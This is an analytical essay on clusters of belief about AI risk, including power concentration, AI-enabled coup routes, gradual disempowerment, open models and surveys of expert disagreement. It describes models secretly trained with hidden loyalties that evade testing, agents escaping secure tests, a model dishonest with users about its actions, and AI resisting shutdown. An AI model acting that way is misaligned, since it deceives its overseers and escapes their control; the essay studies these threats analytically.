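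The two arguments can lead to different verdicts on the same system. A perfectly fair hiring system owned by one company and used by every employer would satisfy a critic who cared only about bias, but it would alarm AI Now. A small town's biased system for awarding benefits would do the reverse. In practice the same people often make both arguments. Brennan and colleagues credit Gebru and Arvind Narayanan, co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", among others, with contributions and feedback. Agreement among these three camps is therefore weaker evidence than it would be without such contact.

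### The beliefs that come with them

People who make either argument usually also doubt claims about what AI can do, prefer evidence of present harm, distrust AI companies, and want democratic control.

Distrust follows fairly directly from the premises, since companies that profit from weak rules have a reason to ask for them. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend a "zero trust" policy, with firm bans on the most harmful uses and no role for companies in evaluating their own products. Someone who admired every executive at these companies could still want outside inspectors, as we do for restaurants.

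The case for democratic control also assumes that the people affected would use it well. Brennan and colleagues put most of their hope in organised workers, such as nurses who bargain over how their hospital uses AI. They can't simply mean control by the state, because immigration enforcement is one of their main examples of AI abuse. But a majority might vote for more surveillance of immigrants, and democratic control would then conflict with protecting people who have little say. Putting affected communities in charge, as DAIR proposes, avoids this problem but makes it harder to decide who counts as affected.

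Preferring present evidence is a standard of evidence that neither argument strictly needs. When Brennan and colleagues point to more than a decade of harm from automated decisions in banking, hiring and criminal justice, they are also forecasting that the next decade will be similar. This forecast has a better record behind it than one about superintelligence, but it would be less reliable if AI changed so much that the record no longer applied.

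Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared DAIR's research philosophy with texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the technology investor Marc Andreessen. They found that DAIR presents refusing harmful systems as a way to shape the future. But they also accuse critical AI scholars of fatalism, for suggesting that AI's harms are too deeply rooted for regulation to help. The charge may fit some academic writing, but not AI Now, which publishes a list of things to do and insists that the industry's success "isn't inevitable".

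### Can an overrated technology be dangerous?

Critics of this bundle see a contradiction in it: if AI is mostly hype, owning it should not give anyone great power. Brennan and colleagues anticipate this objection, describing the industry's power as real and growing, yet also "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". The best defence of this position is that investment, surveillance and a weaker position for workers can all give companies power without superintelligence.

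Investment brings power before the technology has proved itself. In 2019, Indiana exempted data centres from sales tax on electricity, which is normally 7 per cent, for up to fifty years. A local utility estimated that a 1,000-megawatt centre would spend $492.6 million a year on electricity, so the exemption could cost the state

0.07 × $492.6 million × 50 ≈ $1.7 billion.

Brennan and colleagues also warn that utilities are planning new infrastructure for data centres whose minimum contracts last only about two years on average. If the boom ends, technology companies can cancel leases or find other uses for their buildings, but the utilities' other customers may have to pay for power lines that nobody needs.

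Surveillance also needs only modest technology. An employer can count keystrokes with simple software. A shop can charge each customer a different price based on a crude guess about what they will pay, leaving the customer to complain if the guess is wrong.

A poor substitute for workers can also lower their wages without replacing them. Suppose a worker brings in $60 an hour for an employer and could earn $20 elsewhere. If the employer has no alternative, there is $40 to bargain over, and an even split gives a wage of $40. If the employer could instead use an AI tool that brings in $25 an hour after costs, any deal must leave the worker at least $20 and the employer at least $25. That leaves only $15 to split, so the wage falls to $27.50, even though the employer still hires the worker and never uses the tool.

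The wage falls just as far if the worker wrongly believes that the tool works, so hype can itself be a source of power. This power is fragile, though, because workers can call the bluff and learn from colleagues elsewhere that the tool is useless. That fits "inflated" and "contingent" quite well.

In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) draws on Gebru and Émile Torres's account of the ideologies behind AI companies. Maréchal warns that technology billionaires want a world in which other people are superfluous, but also dismisses their claims about superintelligence as speculative hype. These views are compatible if the danger lies in the attempt, since people can wreck institutions while pursuing something impossible. But this defence doesn't cover the fear that people will actually become superfluous, which requires very capable AI. If AI can't do most people's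 jobs, its owners will still need those people, who can still strike.

### Which doubts survived 2026

Later results have undermined several of AI Now's doubts about AI's abilities. Brennan and colleagues cite Bender and others for the view that large models can't create, and can only reflect, compress or remix what humans have already made. This was hard to maintain once AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Calling those proofs remixes of known steps wouldn't distinguish them from most human proofs. Brennan and colleagues also complained that tests such as FrontierMath measured only a narrow ability to answer closed questions, and described OpenAI's agents as filling out forms. The agents of late 2026 answer questions nobody knew the answer to, and two of them broke into the AI Security Institute's best-defended network.

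They also relied on a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Events haven't refuted this forecast, because AI still can't do everything people can. But it predates most of the progress described here, so it is weak evidence now.

Doubts about reliability have held up much better. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest with users about what it had done, which would trouble a hospital as much as any failure of intelligence. Grossman's *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (2026) argues that many harms come from people overrating AI. His most serious example is the American bombing of an Iranian school, which he blames on the military relying too heavily on AI to choose targets. Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings, so the cause isn't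 settled. Another example is the allegation that the insurer UnitedHealth used an error-prone model to deny claims.

The doubt about profitability is harder to judge. Brennan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no profitable uses of AI existed or were on the horizon. Maréchal reports that SpaceX, which pitched itself to investors partly on the promise of AGI, was worth over $2 trillion in September 2026. But that valuation reflects investors' hopes and includes a rocket business, so it is weak evidence of whether the AI makes a profit.

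Giving up the outdated doubts would make the political-economy argument stronger. If the tool in the wage example improved until it brought in $40 an hour, the worker's wage would fall to $20, and if it improved further, the employer would have no reason to hire the worker at all. Staff at the AI Now Institute already rely less on the claim that AI doesn't work. According to the institute's *Press* page, its researcher Boyan Milanov responded in October to reports of AI agents going rogue by accepting that the incidents happened but blaming the companies for neglecting standard cybersecurity. In November its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims".

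### Does talk of extinction distract?

Many people in this camp say talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Bender and Hanna published a similar appeal in Scientific American the same year. The claim can mean that the public worries less about present harms, that lawmakers spend less time on them, or that funders give them less money. Brennan and colleagues are mostly concerned with policy, and say extinction talk has reduced a broad debate to whether AI should go faster or slower.

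Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether these narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 people in the United States, then 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, then 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. The first study then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second asked instead how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be,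 and the third asked all three questions.

The headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in an earlier study | Change in the third study |
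|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Significance if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only one of these six changes, the increase of 0.18, was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck. The fall of 0.42 is the paper's best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold (an adjusted P value of 0.051, when significance requires less than 0.05) and didn't recur in the larger third study. The plausible range implied by that study's unadjusted P value of 0.45 runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction is still possible but a large one looks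 unlikely.

Participants in every group of the third study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and says that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

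The experiments can't support so strong a claim. People can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a committee with ten hearings a year has to divide them to cover both. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the first two studies to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but their test of the distraction claim uses the ratings. They didn't study research budgets, lawmakers' time or newspaper space, where a trade-off is most likely. Five headlines on one day in 2024 are also very different from the weeks of front-page warnings in 2026.

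Researchers could test the political version by comparing how many hearings, laws and grants dealt with present harms before and after a surge of extinction talk. Fear of extinction might leave legislators less willing to address present harms, or it might help create an AI regulator that also investigates biased hiring software.

### The executives' warnings of September 2026

That September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk joined calls to slow AI development because of the danger to humanity. Within days, Lennard (2026) responded in the Intercept with *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She doesn't claim to know whether the executives were sincere, but writes that, either way, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She finds the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were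 turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

The timing has another obvious explanation, since Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Opposition to data centres also continued after the executives spoke. AI Now's press page shows that in October New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of the state's moratorium on data centres. It also lists a discussion from after the November elections entitled "Americans vote down data centers, AI and oligarchy". This doesn't refute Lennard, because opposition might have grown faster without the warnings, but if the warnings were meant to change the subject, they didn't work very well.

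Others saw the warnings as advertising. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their products could end humanity are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) brought the same idea to business readers in Fortune. Some investors plausibly find danger impressive. But Lennard mentions that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which is not what one would expect if the warnings worked as a sales pitch.

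Gebru told Duran that the companies had been amplifying the rhetoric ahead of plans to sell shares to the public, and were now using it as an excuse not to sell them. Both could be true at different times. But if selling shares and not selling them both count as evidence of self-interest, neither choice can count against the theory, just as no safety test could reduce some kinds of pessimism. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the executives sincerely fear losing control, according to Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026). Bourgon has wanted such statements for years and has his own reasons to welcome them. His view is also compatible with Lennard's main point, because executives can sincerely hold a belief that is convenient for them.

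Better evidence for the critics came on 29 September, when Donald Trump and leading technology executives, including Amodei and Musk, signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru calls this kind of outcome "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the rules it wants. She accuses the companies of seeking "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. Weeks of warnings had ended without binding rules, but the warnings may not have been the reason, since an administration friendly to the industry might have preferred voluntary standards anyway.

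Some on the left rejected the distraction claim altogether. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) argued in The Nation that recent reports of AI's destructive power are reason to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively". Someone can distrust AI companies as much as Gebru does and still think the machines themselves are dangerous.

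## Concentration first among people who expect very powerful AI

Some people worry about concentration of power because they expect AI to work extraordinarily well, whereas the AI Now Institute's case against AI companies doesn't require the technology to work well. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing careers, starts from the possibility that within a decade the leading AI projects will run millions of superintelligent systems. These systems could do much of the world's work, and whoever chose their goals could make all the important decisions about the future. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the guide, is a researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the arrival of advanced AI.

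80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, counts concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems but ranks takeover by power-seeking AI above it. It knows of only a few dozen people working on concentration of power. Even so, it advises most readers just to bear the risk in mind for now, partly because badly executed plans could backfire.

### Ruling without helpers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep turning up. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this need spreads power through society, and that advanced AI could remove that need.

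Some invented numbers show how much protection the need for helpers gives. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that all 100 go along is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6 per cent.

If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five officers, the chance rises to about 77 per cent. Real officers don't decide independently, because they watch one another to guess which side will win. That is partly why, as 80,000 Hours points out, a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other forces to stay out. Copies of a single AI model are even less independent, so if one copy obeys an illegal order, the others probably will too.

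Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup. In one, a head of state openly insists that military and government AI obey the leader rather than the law, then uses it to replace the people who might have refused to cooperate. This requires no hacking or deception, and each replacement could look like ordinary cost-cutting.

Another route is hidden loyalty, where someone at an AI company trains a model to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. Testers can check only the situations they think of, so they may never see the loyalty. If the company uses that model to help build later ones, the later models may inherit its loyalty, and one of them may end up running an army's drones.

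On the third route, a few officials or executives have exclusive access to the strongest AI. It could help them design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers. For example, a defence minister who alone controlled the flaw-finding model could use it to disable the units most likely to resist a coup. This could work even if the model had no special loyalty to the minister, as long as nobody could stop the minister from using it.

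The proposed safeguards are meant to block these routes. Companies and governments should adopt rules against using AI for a coup and train their systems to refuse requests to help with one, whoever makes them. Auditors should check the systems for hidden loyalties, and companies should protect their models from their own senior staff as well as from outsiders. Several groups should have access to the most capable systems, so that a legislature or court isn't helpless against a president who has them. Governments should also buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, though this protects less if the suppliers' models were derived from the same earlier model.

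These measures require powerful people to limit themselves. Davidson and colleagues think many of them might agree while nobody knows who will be able to seize power, since most would lose if a rival did. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point, but warns that leaders might later remove limits they find inconvenient. It also acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. That record is reassuring only while a coup still needs many people, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to change that.

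Hadshar has since put more weight on slower routes, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours in December 2025. In the interview, Hadshar describes a country where elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. In her written guide, she imagines how a country might get there. The US government merges all AI development under a council that includes executives from a company called Apex and relies on Apex's AI for advice. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's models predict economic collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The executives eventually become strong enough to seize control openly, but they don't need to.

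This would concentrate power as surely as a coup would, but at no point could a general or judge recognise an attack. It would also be much harder to test for in advance. An auditor can search a model for a secret loyalty, but advice that favours Apex might be an ordinary mistake or even good advice.

### When institutions stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where nobody plots anything and perhaps no human wins. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

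1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and spend money, and partly because these systems can't run without human work.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role.
3. Competition pushes firms and governments to use it, because those that hold back fall behind.
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, since they no longer need them.
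5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend in another. For example, firms that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying against the taxes that would support those workers.
6. People may therefore lose control of their civilisation for good, without any AI system having tried to take it.

A government funded by income tax has a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. That reason weakens if AI companies pay most of the taxes. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about states funded by oil. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions can survive this change in incentives, at least while citizens still do most of the work.

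Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, customs that left their followers too poor or sick to survive tended to disappear with them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson calls it a "great point" that this limit would no longer apply once AI had made human labour obsolete. Customs could then spread even if they were terrible for people.

This scenario is hard to classify as either misalignment or concentration. A hospital's AI might cut staff costs, an insurer's AI might deny expensive claims and a ministry's AI might raise revenue, each exactly as its users intended. None of these systems is misaligned in the sense of having aims that nobody gave it. Power isn't necessarily concentrated either, because the people in charge may only be approving decisions they can't understand and dare not reverse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI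 Risks* (2025) classifies the scenario as gradual loss of control, an unintentional danger that many agents produce together. It would also fit Shah and colleagues' category of structural risks.

Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment needs a separate category. He thinks the convincing versions either rely on misalignment or end with power concentrated among humans. If AI serves its owners faithfully, they can have it invest their money and protect their interests, so they should stay powerful even without wages. If officials saw their power slipping away, they could change their AI's goals unless the AI resisted, which would be misalignment. And if only a few people own the AI, the result is ordinary concentration of power.

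Kulveit replied that an institution's AI may serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has practically no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. People might likewise nominally receive income from AI but have little control over it. The example is imperfect because British kings didn't lose their powers through gradual neglect alone. Parliament's side fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him, and a later king fled the country. Those powers also went to other people who wanted them. It is harder to find a historical case in which one group of humans lost power and no other group gained it.

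Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit accepts that the scenario involves misalignment if an aligned AI must carry out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, but denies it if an aligned AI only has to do what its developer wants and resolve conflicts among the developer's wishes reasonably well. In that narrower sense, researchers could align every system and people could still lose their influence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats this as "Phase 2", in which AI is better than people at essentially everything and people must somehow still keep control. Someone who puts misalignment first can accept all this and still regard it as a later problem.

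The argument also assumes that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points this out in criticising the mechanisms in Kulveit and colleagues' paper and in a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. This assumption needs defending, because people who lose their incomes stop buying things, and they may riot or elect a government that halts the whole process. Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition between countries to make a halt difficult. But such a crisis would at least give people a warning, which the word "gradual" seems to rule out.

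### Safety rules as the source of the danger

Another group thinks that efforts to prevent misuse and misalignment would themselves concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made the case early. In 2023 a white paper, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licensing them. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, replied with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

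1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm.
2. Rules that demand such a guarantee force companies to keep the full model to themselves and offer the public a narrow, supervised service.
3. People with the full model can retrain it, study its parameters and use it to build better models, so they pull further ahead.
4. People who want power will steal the model, pay to train their own, or work their way into the companies and agencies that control it.
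5. The rules therefore leave the most powerful technology with a few groups, some of them unscrupulous, and leave everyone else defenceless.

Howard is most concerned with the possibility that AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If it stops well short of that, he thinks licensing would be a shame but bearable. Yet when he argues that regulators have time, he cites a forecast of less than a 1 per cent chance of transformative AGI by 2043. These positions are consistent, because he can describe what would follow from powerful AI without predicting it. But progress in 2026 has made such a low figure hard to defend, which weakens his case for waiting.

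He also seems to argue both that restriction fails to contain models and that it concentrates them. If, as he suggests, thieves can easily copy a model and volunteers can train one on their gaming computers, then power shouldn't stay with a few companies for long. He answers that the rules would mainly bind people who obey them, so criminals and governments would get the full model while a hospital would get only the supervised service.

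Howard would regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. People who cause harm would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and sometimes pass an audit. He argues that development can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI agents broke out of a secure test in July 2026, which is a problem for this view because developers have to run a model to find out what it can do.

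A more moderate version of the argument has developed since. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and rejects "openness at all costs". But he objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work on the best models. In June 2026 Anthropic drew criticism for a policy that could silently make its AI's answers worse when users seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy, but Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was the company's assumption that the decision was its to make. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons where independent scientists could use state-of-the-art models and large amounts of computing power.

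Howard hasn't changed his mind either. In a thread that month, which Willison (2026) reproduced, he proposed a rule for laboratories that say they want to slow AI's self-improvement. Whichever laboratory has the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard says that the frontier then wouldn't advance "by definition", but a rival could use the model to build a better one. The rule would do more to prevent any laboratory from keeping its lead. That is closer to Howard's real aim, since he adds that he would rather open up AI's self-improvement than slow it.

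### What open models can and can't equalise

The main reply is that publishing a model gives it to attackers as well as defenders. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that if a model's risks are extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of openness, its developers should not release it openly, at least not initially. They looked for other ways to get those benefits, such as letting vetted researchers study a model closely without giving them a copy. Howard concedes that an open model can never offer the same safety guarantees as a closed one, because anyone can retrain it. He relies on defenders far outnumbering attackers, but as in the dispute over nonproliferation, this is more likely to work against software flaws than against plagues.

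Open models also do little to spread computing power. Suppose a company can run a million copies of a model at once, while a university has the computing power to run a thousand. If the company publishes the model, the university goes from no copies to a thousand, but the company still has a thousand times as many. A thousand copies might be plenty for checking the model for a hidden loyalty, but not for competing with the company or resisting it in a crisis.

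Howard answered in 2023 that gaming machines held more of the world's computing power than AI did, and that volunteers could pool it. But home computers exchange data far more slowly than chips in the same data centre, and the best models have become much more expensive to train. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new one in the billions of dollars, and accepts that even a well-funded commons wouldn't match the largest laboratories' budgets. He hopes scarcity will push the commons' researchers towards ideas the laboratories overlook. He also compares AI with the early internet, whose open protocols let anyone build on it. Following a protocol costs almost nothing, though, so the comparison works better for access to finished models than for training them.

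Openness can conflict with the safeguards against coups. Publishing a model ends exclusive access to it and lets outsiders check it for hidden loyalties. But it also lets a general download the model, remove its refusal to help with coups and train it to obey no one else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's proposal to share access among several institutions avoids part of this problem, but someone must choose the institutions. Howard would see that choice as another source of concentration.

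### One priority and several bundles

| Version | AI it expects | Who gains unchecked power | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now | Profitable for its owners, often overrated | Large technology companies | Firm bans, outside inspection, organised workers |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Able to replace soldiers and officials | A leader or small group | Audits, shared access, AI that refuses to help |
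| Howard | Possibly the most powerful technology ever | Licensed companies, and whoever steals from them | Open models, rules on use |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Better than people in nearly every role | Perhaps nobody | Measuring and protecting human influence |

If AI stopped improving, most of AI Now's complaints about surveillance, wages and lobbying would still apply, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would lose most of their case, because today's AI can't replace an army. The two groups reach similar priorities from nearly opposite forecasts, so their agreement isn't evidence for either forecast. Someone who changes their mind about how powerful AI will become can still have a reason to fear concentration. But if they come to expect very powerful AI, they may no longer have a reason to put concentration first, because such AI would also make misalignment more dangerous.

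The open-model argument has also attracted people with opposite forecasts. Konwinski takes catastrophic risks seriously, whereas the computer scientist Yann LeCun told the UN's Open Source Week in 2026 that fears about AI are overblown, according to Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). The argument also has different political allies from AI Now. Marginal Revolution's *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023) recommended Howard's essay and asked readers not to forget "these basic truths". Marginal Revolution is an economics blog that generally favours free markets, while AI Now would be unlikely to look to free markets for protection from large companies.

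Several bundles of belief therefore share the concentration-first priority. Its holders agree that, in Konwinski's words, "good intentions are not a governance system", and they would all distrust a rule that let only three vetted companies hold the flaw-finding model, but they disagree about what should replace it. Howard would probably publish the model, while Davidson and colleagues might accept the rule if legislators, courts and auditors also had access. AI Now would want inspectors the companies don't choose, and might ask whether hospitals should depend on the model at all. Kulveit and colleagues could approve of any of these arrangements and still worry about what happens when the hospital no longer needs its staff. If we know that someone puts concentration first, we can usually infer how they feel about unchecked power, but not much about what they expect from AI or whether they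 would let people download it.

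## What surveys and debates show about which beliefs go together

The bundles described so far come mostly from books and essays, whose writers chose which of their beliefs to present together. Surveys can show whether less prominent people combine the same beliefs. Several studies have found that beliefs about AI cluster, but nearly all compare people worried about AI with people who aren't. So they help explain why some people fear AI, but not why one worried person works on misalignment and another on concentration of power.

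### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with nine statements based on common objections from 42 interviews with AI experts.

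The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The second cluster is the "uncontrollable agent" view, that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

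Most of these links make sense without assuming that people pick up their beliefs from their community. For example, someone who thinks an AI has no goals would also think it has no reason to resist being turned off. But some of the clustering only shows that people answered consistently, because two of the statements, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should worry about them, are nearly opposites.

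The averages for each profession show where the disagreement lies.

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
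| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

All three professions lean slightly towards expecting self-preservation drives. They differ much more over whether people could still turn the system off, which suggests that they disagree more about AI's ability to achieve its goals than about what those goals will be.

The statement about AI welfare hardly correlated with the other statements, which is reasonable because whether an AI can suffer has little bearing on whether it is dangerous. Field describes support for the statement as similar across professions, but safety researchers scored it a full point higher than other respondents did. The idea may circulate in their community, but the difference may also be partly chance. Only about 9 per cent of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and their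 averages are all consistent with a group of seven people.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about AI safety research. For example, 41 per cent of people who knew little about scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors) thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 15 per cent of people who knew it fairly well. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But worry also leads people to read about a subject, and a community can both make its members worried and introduce them to the research, as in the earlier example of two communities with unrelated beliefs.

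An experiment within the survey could have helped separate these explanations. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Field takes this as evidence that people hold robust worldviews. However, only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so only a large effect would have shown up clearly. A few minutes' reading is also a weak test of how familiarity with a whole field would affect opinions.

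### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to change their minds. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two experts on the subject. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. The journal Risk Analysis published a version of the study in December 2025.

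| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI causes extinction or another severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

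Many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments they heard during the project. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.

Ignorance of the arguments doesn't explain the gap either. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, and each side could summarise the other's case well. This counts against Field's suggestion that scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, at least among people this diligent.

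Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would arrive by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated how far the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic. The gap would shrink from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by

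(22.7 − 21.48) / 22.7 ≈ 5 per cent.

This figure is an average over both possible answers, so one of them could narrow the gap by more. But even an alarming result may leave a large gap. In one of the institute's illustrations, a sceptic starts with an estimate of 1 per cent and sees a one-in-five chance of an alarming result. That result would more than triple the estimate, to 3.4 per cent, but leave it far below the concerned group's 20 per cent.

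Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought humanity was unlikely to go extinct quickly. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for other species, as the arrival of humans was for large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

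That looks like a difference in standards of evidence, which could affect people's views on many subjects besides AI. But most of the sceptics were professional-standard forecasters, and the concerned group came largely through one community. The two groups therefore differed in training and friends as well as standards of evidence, and we can't tell from the study which mattered most. Participants on both sides said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mainly because people expect trusted colleagues to respond to new information, though it doesn't rule out conformity.

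Failure to converge also happens outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

The study defined existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. A permanent dictatorship that used AI to rule eight billion people would not count, so someone who considered that the greatest danger could give a very low forecast and look like a sceptic. The institute acknowledges that members of each group disagreed about which dangers were most likely, and leaves the study of those schools of thought to future research.

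### Disputes about causes and disputes about values

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme about technology and science, to find out why people disagree about AI. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for the points where the two contradicted each other.

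A root disagreement is one that would remain even if two people settled all their others. Yann LeCun and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Four of their other disagreements would disappear if they agreed about speed.

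The arguments about existential risk contained 209 conclusions and produced 12,761 root disagreements. The table compares the kinds of premise people used with the kinds they disagreed about.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |
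| Definition (the remainder) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements but only about two-fifths of the premises. Values mattered less than you would expect from how often people mentioned or assumed them. Koçak and colleagues point out that the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion by a completely different method.

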